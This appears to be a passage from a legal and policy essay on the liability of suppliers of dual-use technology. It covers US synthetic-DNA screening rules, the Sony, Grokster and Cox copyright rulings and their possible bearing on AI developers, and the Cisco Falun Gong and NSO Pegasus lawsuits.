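4. If the screener flags the order, it notifies federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier looks into the order and reports any concern that it cannot resolve.
5. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

A flagged DNA order may be legitimate. A vaccine laboratory can have good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus, but the same order from a stranger with no laboratory would be worrying. The supplier therefore needs to know both the sequence and the customer. With both, it can judge the buyer's purpose better than the host of a port scanner can judge a user's purpose from a network address.

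Lists are also a problem for screening DNA orders. The 2024 framework at first concentrated on sequences from agents that the government already regulated. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also asked suppliers to try to screen for other sequences, from any organism, known to contribute to disease or toxicity. NIST will now maintain the list. Suppliers can apply an addition to the next order, which is a considerable advantage over a review done before an experiment began.

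Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that the screening software then in use had gaps, and that its makers had since improved it. Developers of design programs can help too. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has built a trial system called SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-generated protein designs without spoiling their function, to give DNA suppliers more confidence about the sequences they make. A developer can build watermarking into a program without knowing anything about its future users. But a sequence without a watermark could come from nature or from another developer's program, so a supplier still has to screen it.

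### Who has to screen

The November policy binds buyers. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and synthesisers, from an "Adherent Supplier" that meets the requirements. A supplier may choose not to screen, but then these buyers cannot order from it. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. They do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

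Benchtop synthesisers posed a harder problem, because a laboratory that owns one can enter a sequence without sending it to a supplier, much as someone can run released code without going through its developer. The policy requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This makes a machine that the laboratory owns closer to a hosted service.

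*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that many older machines still in use remain open to abuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old machines back but does not require them to. Gronvall also notes that the policy applies only in the United States.

Hopkins (2026), *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares the American measures with parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and buyers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make checks a legal duty. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law. ARI (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible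 Innovation, cites it as a sign of international progress. The American research policy does not change export licensing for dual-use goods, which is a separate system.

### Suppliers that do not take part

A customer refused by one supplier can try another. If some suppliers don't screen and a malicious buyer can tell which ones, the others' checks won't stop that buyer. Screening also costs money, so suppliers that skip it can charge less. According to NTI, the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that leave out safeguards.

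The protection that screening provides depends heavily on what the buyer knows. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. It calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, a malicious buyer who picked a supplier at random would meet a working check 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid checks entirely.

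For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want governments and companies to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through. That will be awkward in the United States, where health officials are to publish a list of Adherent Suppliers so that grant holders know where they may buy. The list will help honest laboratories, but it could also help others narrow down which suppliers don't screen orders.

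A law that covered every supplier would remove this difficulty, at least within one country, because no lawful supplier would be left off the list. Two bipartisan bills before Congress would move towards this. NTI wants Congress to merge them into one law that applies to every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. An open letter of June 2026 also asked for mandatory screening. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA.

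Both groups have something to gain. DNA companies that already screen would like their cheaper competitors to bear the same cost, and AI companies may face less pressure to restrict their own models if somebody else checks the DNA. But their argument is sound whatever their motives. A supplier sees the exact sequence shortly before making it, while the developer of a chatbot or design program often doesn't know whether anyone will try to make what a user asked about.

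The effect of an American law on suppliers abroad is less clear. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that mandatory screening would help American firms, because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins likewise thinks that conditions on market access may spread screening to other countries without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a foreign supplier with no American customers would not have this reason to screen.

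Mandatory rules would therefore close most of the gap inside the United States and an uncertain part of it elsewhere. They would not cover people who alter an existing microbe without ordering new DNA, a route that Gronvall thinks the policy neglects. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also quoted by 王, worries about buyers who divide an order among several suppliers, which no supplier can detect from its own records. He still expects the November policy to make misuse harder, and hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, since those would help against an epidemic from any source.

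## Copying technology from the video recorder to the internet provider

The US Supreme Court decided in March 2026 that an internet provider can usually keep serving a customer after repeated reports that the customer is copying music illegally, without becoming liable for the copying. The decision built on two earlier cases about video recorders and file-sharing software. American DNA suppliers, by contrast, have to look into suspicious orders if they want federally funded customers.

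Infringement is the unauthorised copying of a protected work. The Copyright Act has no express rule about people who help others infringe, so judges have developed two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory infringement requires some fault in encouraging or helping the infringer. Vicarious liability applies even if a company doesn't know about the infringement, as long as it profits directly from it and has the right and ability to stop it. The Supreme Court decided the three cases on the basis of contributory infringement.

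### The Betamax and the staple-article rule

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. The owner chose the channel and the time, and Sony had no contact with the owner after the sale. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), surveys by both sides found that most people mainly recorded programmes to watch once at a later time, though many also built tape libraries. The Court considered recording for later viewing lawful because the main sports leagues did not object to it, and because even without permission it was fair use, an exception to copyright. The two studios owned well under 10% of television programming, so a ban would also have affected broadcasters who were happy for people to record.

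No copyright precedent covered a seller in Sony's position, so the Court borrowed a rule from patent law. That law prohibits selling a component knowing that it is specially made for infringing a patent, but exempts a "staple article", an ordinary commodity with substantial lawful uses. If an inventor has patented a coffee machine, for example, a firm is liable for knowingly selling a valve useful only for building unlicensed copies, but not for selling ordinary screws, even if some of them end up in the copies. Otherwise the inventor would gain control over the trade in screws, which the patent does not cover.

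The Court thought that film studios should not gain control over video recorders in this way. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". This test is lenient because the lawful uses need not outnumber the unlawful ones and the Court did not say how many would be substantial. The decision was close. Ochoa (2026) reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, before Justice O'Connor changed her mind.

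### Grokster and the evidence of intent

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) involved two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away file-sharing software. Users copied files directly from one another's computers. Neither company ran a central server, so neither could see who was copying what. A statistician working for the film and music companies that sued them found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted, and the defendants conceded that most downloads were infringing. A court of appeals still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, because the software had lawful uses and the companies did not know of particular infringements at a time when they could have acted.

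The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside. It explained *Sony* as a rule about presuming intent. A court can presume from the sale of a product that the seller wants infringement if the product is good for nothing else, but not if it also has substantial lawful uses, even when the seller knows that some buyers will misuse it. The rule doesn't protect a seller when other evidence shows that intent. Under the doctrine of inducement, someone who distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or active steps, is liable for the infringement that results.

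There was a lot of evidence of that kind:

- Both companies pursued former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had sued. StreamCast drafted advertisements calling its software the "#1 alternative to Napster". Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find Grokster.
- Both answered users who wrote in for help with playing copyrighted films they had downloaded. Morpheus let people search for "Top 40" songs, and Grokster's newsletter promoted popular copyrighted music.
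- Neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of organisations that it suspected of monitoring infringement on its network.
- Both sold advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and most of that use was infringing.

The Court said that neither the lack of filters nor the advertising income would have been enough alone to establish liability, and that ordinary technical support and updates would not establish it either. StreamCast's draft advertisements were evidence of its purpose whether or not it ever published them.

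The California court in *Lauria* was willing to let a jury infer intent from a high proportion of criminal customers, but in *Grokster* the 90% figure mattered less than the emails and advertisements. The justices did not settle whether the other 10% was a "substantial" lawful use. Justice Ginsburg, writing for three of them, thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak to end the case in the companies' favour. Justice Breyer thought that *Sony* protected any product not used almost exclusively to infringe, and that these programs qualified.

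### Cox and the 163,000 notices

By then the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 had created "safe harbours" that protect online services from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions. A service that hosts other people's material must remove infringing items when the copyright owner sends a notice, a procedure known as notice and takedown. Every service that wants protection, including one that only connects people to the internet, must also have and apply a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Meanwhile, lower courts held companies liable for infringement that they knew about and materially contributed to.

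In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent more than 163,000 notices to Cox Communications, an internet provider, identifying accounts that had apparently shared music illegally. Cox had a 13-stage policy that started with polite requests. According to Ochoa, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in those two years and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

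The court of appeals rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and would have earned the same if all its subscribers had stopped infringing. But it upheld the finding of contributory infringement, reasoning that supplying a product to someone, knowing that they will use it to infringe, is enough. It ordered a new trial on damages.

On 25 March 2026 all nine justices ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains the reasoning of Justice Thomas, who wrote for seven of them. A provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially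 significant lawful use. Cox had not promoted infringement, and it had sent warnings and suspended some accounts. Because internet access also plainly has other uses, Cox's knowledge about particular subscribers was not enough to make it liable.

Ochoa objects that the majority treated a service like a product. Sony could not have known which buyers would infringe, and could have done nothing about them after the sale. Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers, received notices about particular accounts, and could close those accounts. The ruling therefore gives a company that can stop misuse much the same protection as one that cannot. This is a good objection, although Cox's only strong remedy was to cut off a household's internet connection, which Ochoa agrees would be disproportionate. A company that hosts an AI model has a milder remedy, since it can refuse one request and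 still answer others.

The law review article *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends *Cox* because it replaced confused lower-court rules with a workable rule. Ochoa concedes that the rule is clear but prefers the approach of the two justices who wrote separately.

### The separate opinion and the safe harbour

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but saw no reason to limit plaintiffs to inducement and tailoring. She would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a helper knew. She thought Cox knew too little for a court to do so. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that somebody was likely to infringe again over that connection, but not which member of the family, or whether it was a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Identifying the infringer was harder still on connections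 to hospitals, military bases and university housing. On her approach, a provider that knew exactly who was about to infringe might be liable. Under the majority's rule, it would be liable only if it had also encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it.

Sotomayor also argued that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence". Congress had offered providers protection from lawsuits if they took reasonable steps against infringement. If a provider faces no realistic risk of liability whatever it does, it has no reason to pay for those steps. The majority replied that the safe harbours are only defences and do not create liability. Goldstein (2026) takes Sotomayor's side in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*. The majority is right about what the statute does, but that doesn't answer her point about incentives.

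Her objection is strongest for companies like Cox. They store none of the files, so they never had to take anything down, but they have now lost most of their reason to disconnect repeat infringers. Ochoa expects hosts to keep answering takedown notices, because they can also face direct and vicarious claims, which do not require intent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could monitor whether providers stop complying and make some of the conditions compulsory.

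### Social media companies and gun makers

The Court had already been cautious about holding general services liable outside copyright. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their services, but the Court unanimously held that letting them do so on the same terms as everyone else did not amount to aiding the attack. It was just as cautious about a lawful product in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other gun makers.

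However, in *Taamneh* the Court accepted that a supplier might be liable for aiding and abetting if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous to a terrorist group, and it cited the conviction of the morphine seller in *Direct Sales*. The Court later restricted contributory infringement to two forms of proof, but it did not restrict aiding and abetting in this way.

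### Lower courts since March 2026

Judges have so far applied *Cox* mostly at the start of lawsuits, when they must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, 2026) describes one of the first rulings, issued six days after the decision. A photographer claimed that Twitter, now X, had not acted on more than 100 takedown notices, and the judge let the case continue because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the majority opinion, since ignoring a notice is not an active step to encourage infringement and does not make a social network useless for anything but infringement. Ochoa also reads *Cox*, taken literally, to mean that even knowledge of specific infringing files is not enough for liability.

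In July another judge in California dismissed a contributory copyright claim against eBay. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (2026) notes that the plaintiff had no lawyer and would probably have lost under the old law too, but more slowly and at greater cost to eBay.

In one of two other cases involving AI companies, makers of adult films accuse Meta's employees of using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to collect films for training AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026) held that providing servers, networks and accounts would not be enough to make Meta liable under *Cox*. But the film companies had plausibly alleged that Meta also set up an algorithm and private cloud servers for the downloading, and the judge treated these as active steps. The case is about infringement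 by a company's own staff, so it does not settle a developer's responsibility for what its customers do.

In the other case, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors object to part of a toolkit that NVIDIA offers for building language models. As Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explain, the toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a collection of training data that contained pirated books. NVIDIA compared its toolkit to internet access. The authors had challenged only the scripts, and in May 2026 the judge considered those separately. The judge let the claim proceed because the authors had plausibly alleged that the scripts had no lawful use. NVIDIA may still show that the scripts had a lawful use, or that it never intended infringement.

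### What would count as tailoring an AI model

The NVIDIA ruling matters because the result of the tailoring test depends on whether a court examines the whole product or one of its parts. A toolkit with thousands of functions will almost always have lawful uses, even though a single function in it may have none. If courts examined only whole products, a developer could avoid liability for an infringing tool by packaging it with useful ones. Examining parts prevents this without making developers liable for every feature that somebody could misuse, since the part must still lack any substantial lawful use.

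A general-purpose language model or image generator looks more like internet access. The Congressional Research Service concludes that *Cox* makes it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests instead that a model designed to write like the authors it was trained on might itself be tailored to infringement. This argument seems weak, because people use such models to write letters, computer code and original stories, and most of this output copies nobody's work.

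Fine-tuning, or giving a finished model further training for a narrower purpose, makes the question harder. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's books could write new stories in a similar style, which would be a substantial lawful use because copyright does not generally protect style. There would be very little lawful use for a model trained to recite the same books word for word to readers who don't want to buy them. The test depends on what a model can do, so narrow training alone would not make it fail. *Cox* did not address direct infringement, which covers whether the developer was allowed to copy the books for training.

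A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer, or a business using the model, adds to every user's request. Suppose a company uses one to instruct an ordinary model to supply the full lyrics of any song a user names. A court might call the result a tailored service, but the company could answer that some lyrics are out of copyright or licensed. Inducement is the more natural claim. The prompt would be written evidence of what the company wanted, much like StreamCast's draft advertisements, and it would not matter that users never saw it. A prompt telling the model to refuse such requests would help the company, as the warnings helped Cox. If one of the developer's customers wrote the prompt, the plaintiffs would need separate evidence that the developer also wanted infringement.

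None of the rulings since March has concerned a fine-tuned model or a system prompt. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) warns that AI companies could still face liability if they promote infringing uses or build workflows specifically for unauthorised copying.

Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, an image-generating company, in a case that may test *Cox*. Mealey's reported in July, in *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026), that Midjourney wanted the contributory claim dismissed, arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material. The studios reply that *Cox* still allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI companies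 lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* that Disney faces a similar argument from Nanonoble, a Singapore AI company that cited *Cox* within weeks of the decision.

Plaintiffs also have to show that some user actually infringed. A year before *Cox*, a judge dismissed music publishers' contributory infringement claim against Anthropic because they had alleged only that unidentified users might ask its model for song lyrics, but he allowed them to amend it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A company that keeps its model on its own servers has records that could provide this evidence, while a developer of open weights usually has none.

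Hosts may also face vicarious claims, since they can refuse requests and so have some control over what users do. The dispute would then be over whether they benefit financially from the infringement. A flat subscription resembles Cox's monthly fee, but in the Meta case the judge accepted that a company might benefit financially if infringing training data made its models more attractive to customers. Direct claims can also survive where secondary ones fail. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026) describes a suit over 243 songs, many recorded by Eminem, in which the court dismissed every secondary claim against Meta but let the publishers pursue it for allegedly storing unauthorised copies itself.

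### Negligence and product claims

*Cox* is a poor guide to other kinds of lawsuit. The majority was reluctant to extend secondary liability partly because Congress had not written it into the Copyright Act. Even trademark law, which is closely related, still has a stricter rule. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that rule, but the Court did not mention the rule in *Cox*.

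Negligence does not require intent. If the port scanner crashed the clinic's server, the clinic would not have to prove that the developer had encouraged attacks on clinics or that the scanner had no other use. The clinic might still lose for other reasons, such as a court's doubts that the developer owed it a duty. For some online services, Section 230, a federal statute on other people's content, may also block the claim. The lawful uses that protected Sony from liability would not by themselves defeat a product liability claim, since a useful scanner can still be defective.

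## Surveillance technology supplied by Cisco and NSO Group

Sony and Cox each sold a standard product to the general public. Cisco Systems, an American maker of networking equipment, and NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, sold surveillance technology to governments, which decided whom to watch. Members of a Chinese religious movement sued Cisco, alleging that it had customised its products to help the police find them. WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, sued NSO for using its servers to break into phones that NSO's customers had chosen. Cisco won its case and NSO lost, but the difference in outcome had little to do with which company behaved worse.

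### What Cisco allegedly built for China

In 1999 China outlawed the organisations of Falun Gong, a religious movement that then had an estimated 70 to 100 million followers. The Communist Party began a campaign to make followers renounce their beliefs. The US State Department estimates that the authorities have persecuted hundreds of thousands of them, including by torturing them and detaining them in labour camps. To identify followers, the Party planned the Golden Shield, a national system for monitoring internet use. Chinese engineers could not yet build it, so the Party turned to Western companies.

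Thirteen Chinese nationals and one US citizen sued Cisco in California in 2011. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out their allegations, which the judges had to assume were true because the case had not reached trial. Some of what the plaintiffs described was ordinary, such as chips that work like any computer's central processor, network design, testing and maintenance. Other parts, they alleged, were made for use against Falun Gong:

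- Cisco compiled a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong followers, so that the system could pick out individual users. It added new signatures in regular software upgrades.
- It connected databases about followers to its security software. The resulting profiles covered their families, contacts and past interrogations, and police could open them at national, provincial and city level.
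- It supplied an email tool that it marketed as able to recognise the pictures followers often sent one another.
- It trained the police, and agents of an office that the Party had created to persecute Falun Gong, to use the customised technology.

A national network of surveillance cameras falls somewhere between the two groups. Any police force might want one, but the plaintiffs said this one had become a primary means of spotting followers at protests and religious gatherings.

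Like the port scanner's developer, Cisco's engineers didn't know which individual targets their users would enter. The police supplied those names when they used the system, years after Cisco designed it. But if the complaint is accurate, the engineers knew which group those people would belong to and designed parts of the system to find them.

Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive, according to the journalist Jan Wolfe. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief on Cisco's side, describes the sales as lawful exports of networking hardware and software to Chinese law enforcement. No court has decided which account is right, but some evidence comes from outside the complaint. PBS's *Supreme Court hears case on Cisco’s alleged role in China’s persecution* cites documents leaked in 2008, which showed that Cisco saw the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted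 a Chinese official calling Falun Gong an "evil cult". In a presentation from the same year, which the Associated Press reviewed, Cisco said its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. These documents are good evidence that Cisco knew what its customer wanted, but weaker evidence of what it delivered, since sales staff may exaggerate.

### The appeals court's test for helping a crime

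The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014. According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he found it plausible that police had used software custom-designed by Cisco to track believers, but he was not convinced that an American court could hear a case about abuses committed abroad. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claims against Cisco.

Those claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". The Ninth Circuit therefore looked at how international law treats people who help with crimes. It found that a helper is liable only if the help has a substantial effect on the crime and the helper knows that it will assist a crime or is aware of a substantial likelihood that it will.

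Cisco argued that the first requirement covers only help "specifically directed" at a crime. The court found that the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had said this in one ruling and later rejected it. Cisco also argued, much as Sony had about the Betamax, that its tools had lawful uses. The judges accepted that the police used the Golden Shield for some legitimate work, but said this did not make Cisco's help with the persecution any less substantial. They cited the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, who had supplied rebels in Sierra Leone with weapons and a communications system. The judges in that case said even "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" could assist crimes, depending on their actual effect. The Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged that the police had identified each of them through the Golden Shield and could not have done so without it.

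The knowledge requirement protects a maker of satellite phones from being at risk whenever a warlord buys one, as it would be under a test based on effect alone. Two trials after the Second World War illustrate the requirement. A British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and his deputy because they had supplied the SS with Zyklon B, a delousing agent, knowing that it would be used to kill people. Another tribunal acquitted managers of the German company I.G. Farben over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal purpose.

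To show what Cisco knew, the plaintiffs alleged that a company presentation listed *douzheng*, the Party's word for its persecution campaigns, among the key purposes of the Golden Shield. They also alleged that shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights abuses in seven different years between 2002 and 2010, that consultants sent Cisco regular updates describing torture, and that the State Department reported on the abuses every year. The court did not require Cisco to have foreseen the precise crime, just as the English judges in *Jogee* did not require it of the paramilitary guide. But Cisco allegedly knew about one customer and one group of victims, and the gun makers sued by Mexico did not have such specific knowledge.

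Two other federal appeals courts require proof that the helper *wanted* to advance the crime. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with them, but added in a footnote that the allegations against Cisco would probably meet that standard too. The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco won lucrative contracts by tailoring its software, training and marketing to the persecution, and would not have won them otherwise. This reasoning resembles the "stake in the venture" argument against the morphine seller in *Direct Sales*. "Tailoring" has a wider meaning here than in copyright law after *Cox*.

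The plaintiffs would have had a harder case if Cisco had sold the same police standard routers. Cisco would still have known who the buyer was, but the routers would have been just as useful to traffic officers, and it would have been difficult to show that they made much difference to anyone's arrest. Germany's rule on neutral assistance would probably protect such a sale, because the customer's conduct is not aimed solely at a crime. Customisation makes both halves of the Ninth Circuit's test easier to meet, because it connects the product to particular victims and is hard to do without learning who they are.

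Lastly, Cisco argued that it had relied on American trade rules, which required a licence to export police batons, whips and shields, but not networking software or hardware. The court replied that rules which did not deal with networking products could not shield sales of those products from other laws. This seems right, because a government may leave a product unlicensed when most of its uses are harmless, without approving a version customised for persecution. Since Cisco's sales, the European Union has adopted an export clause specifically for cyber-surveillance technology.

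### Why the Supreme Court dismissed the claims

On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit by six votes to three in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Barrett's majority opinion is mostly about who may create a right to sue. The Alien Tort Statute lets federal courts hear certain cases, but it doesn't list the wrongs for which someone can claim damages. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had suggested that judges might occasionally fill this gap themselves. Barrett held that they may not, because the power belongs to Congress and such suits can interfere with foreign policy. She reasoned that if courts can't create a right to sue for the abuses, they can't create one for helping with them.

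As Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent, this holding also stops foreign victims from using the statute against people who commit torture or genocide themselves. The majority exempted only three offences recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a promise of safe passage, and infringing the rights of ambassadors.

The plaintiff with US citizenship had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which makes an individual who "subjects" someone to torture liable for damages. The majority read "subjects" as requiring a closer causal connection than assistance, and noted that Congress mentions helpers explicitly when it wants to include them. Justices Kagan and Jackson agreed with this result, so only Sotomayor dissented from it. This second holding does protect helpers, but it rests on the wording of one statute.

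The Court ruled out this kind of claim under these two statutes without deciding whether Cisco had customised the Golden Shield, what the company knew, or whether such a sale would be acceptable. It also did not reject the Ninth Circuit's view that international law condemns knowing assistance. Sotomayor noted that Cisco had not disputed before the Supreme Court that international law recognises liability for aiding these abuses. Barrett acknowledged that cases of this kind often involve "heinous and inhumane acts", and wrote that the political branches or international bodies might well provide redress.

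### Whether courts should hear such cases

Sotomayor thought the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. The statute does not name piracy or the other two old offences, so judges took them from international law, and she saw no reason why they could not take others from there. In the 1790s, Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought the statute covered other wrongs, including raids into foreign territory to seize slaves. Barrett answered that lawyers of that period believed judges *discovered* such law, while modern judges know they would be making it.

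The policy dispute was mainly about diplomacy. To hold Cisco liable, an American court would first have to find that Chinese officials had broken international law. Judge Christen, who dissented in part from the Ninth Circuit's decision, feared serious consequences for already strained relations with China. When that court declined to rehear the case in 2024, Judge Bumatay wrote for six dissenters and, according to Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*, accused his colleagues of turning the statute "into a sword to punish foreign nations". The Trump administration supported Cisco in the Supreme Court. Barrett also saw a benefit for defendants, since few of these suits reach a final judgment but some have led to settlements of millions of dollars.

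Sotomayor found the worry about diplomacy unconvincing in this case. Congress and the executive branch had publicly condemned the treatment of Falun Gong, and the United States had sanctioned Chinese officials for human rights abuses. China had objected to an earlier Falun Gong suit against its own officials but filed nothing in this one. Some governments have welcomed such suits. The Philippines, for example, urged an American court to hear claims against the estate of its former ruler Ferdinand Marcos. Sotomayor would have let judges dismiss suits that threatened real diplomatic harm and hear the rest. She doubted that this would overwhelm the courts, citing a study that found only 300 suits under the statute up to 2022, of which 52 succeeded.

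Sotomayor has the better argument on the diplomatic risks of this case. A suit against a Californian company seems unlikely to offend China much more than sanctions on Chinese officials. The majority's point about Congress is stronger, because a legislature can decide in advance which products, customers and degrees of knowledge should make a supplier liable. But Congress has not done so, and the ruling leaves victims without a remedy under the Alien Tort Statute in the meantime.

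In *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, criticises the decision. The title is a little too strong, since export controls and sanctions still restrict what American companies can sell. But the government decides whether to enforce those rules, and the rules don't compensate torture victims.

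### What NSO did once a customer named a phone

NSO's spyware, Pegasus, secretly collects information from a person's phone. According to Daily Security Review's *WhatsApp Files Contempt Motion Over New NSO Group Spyware Activity* (2026), the company's standard position is that only vetted government customers use it, and only for lawful intelligence purposes. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. NSO answered that its customers alone operated Pegasus and selected the targets. It also claimed the immunity from lawsuits that foreign governments have, arguing that it had acted on their behalf. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021 because NSO is a private company.

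Court papers unsealed in November 2024 suggested that NSO's customers did very little themselves. According to WhatsApp's brief, a customer only had to enter a phone number and press "Install". NSO's system then installed the spyware through WhatsApp's servers and delivered the data to the customer. WhatsApp's lawyers wrote the brief to win the case, but they relied on testimony from NSO's own staff. One employee testified that NSO decided whether to use WhatsApp to reach a phone. NSO also acknowledged that it had disconnected ten customers over misuse, so it had some control over how customers used the spyware after the sale.

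In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled, without a trial, that NSO was liable for violating federal and Californian laws against computer hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had effectively conceded that its system sent messages through WhatsApp's servers to install Pegasus and to retrieve information. Hamilton also penalised the company for failing to hand over the program's source code properly.

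NSO could not answer WhatsApp's claim by saying that its customers chose the targets. NSO itself had chosen to install its spyware through WhatsApp's servers, and it had no permission to use them this way. WhatsApp therefore considered every such installation an intrusion, whether the phone belonged to a terrorist or a journalist.

### Damages, the injunction and the contempt request

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation for the cost of responding to the attack, and about $167 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that in October Hamilton found the punitive award, roughly 376 times the compensation, excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million. The finding of liability stood, but the cut left NSO owing fairly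 little for the attack. Because the compensation covered WhatsApp's own costs, punitive damages calculated from it did not reflect what the 1,400 users had suffered.

The injunction Hamilton granted at the same time may matter more to NSO than the money. It permanently bars the company from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*, and it appealed in November 2025. The appeal does not suspend the injunction. In May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other organisations asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the injunction, which they see as protection for journalists and human rights defenders (CPJ 2026). The appeal still appeared undecided in early December 2026.

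On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp and Meta told Hamilton that NSO had begun violating the injunction almost immediately. The Wire's *Meta says NSO continued Pegasus operations despite WhatsApp injunction, seeks contempt ruling* (2026) reports that the companies asked her to hold NSO in contempt and impose escalating fines until it complied. A Meta security investigator said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts whose registration patterns, devices and connections matched those from earlier NSO testing.

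Hamilton refused the request on 16 October. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence" and that WhatsApp had relied entirely on the investigator's statement. WhatsApp had withheld details of how he found the accounts because revealing them could help spyware companies avoid detection. Hamilton called this a "calculated risk". She found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

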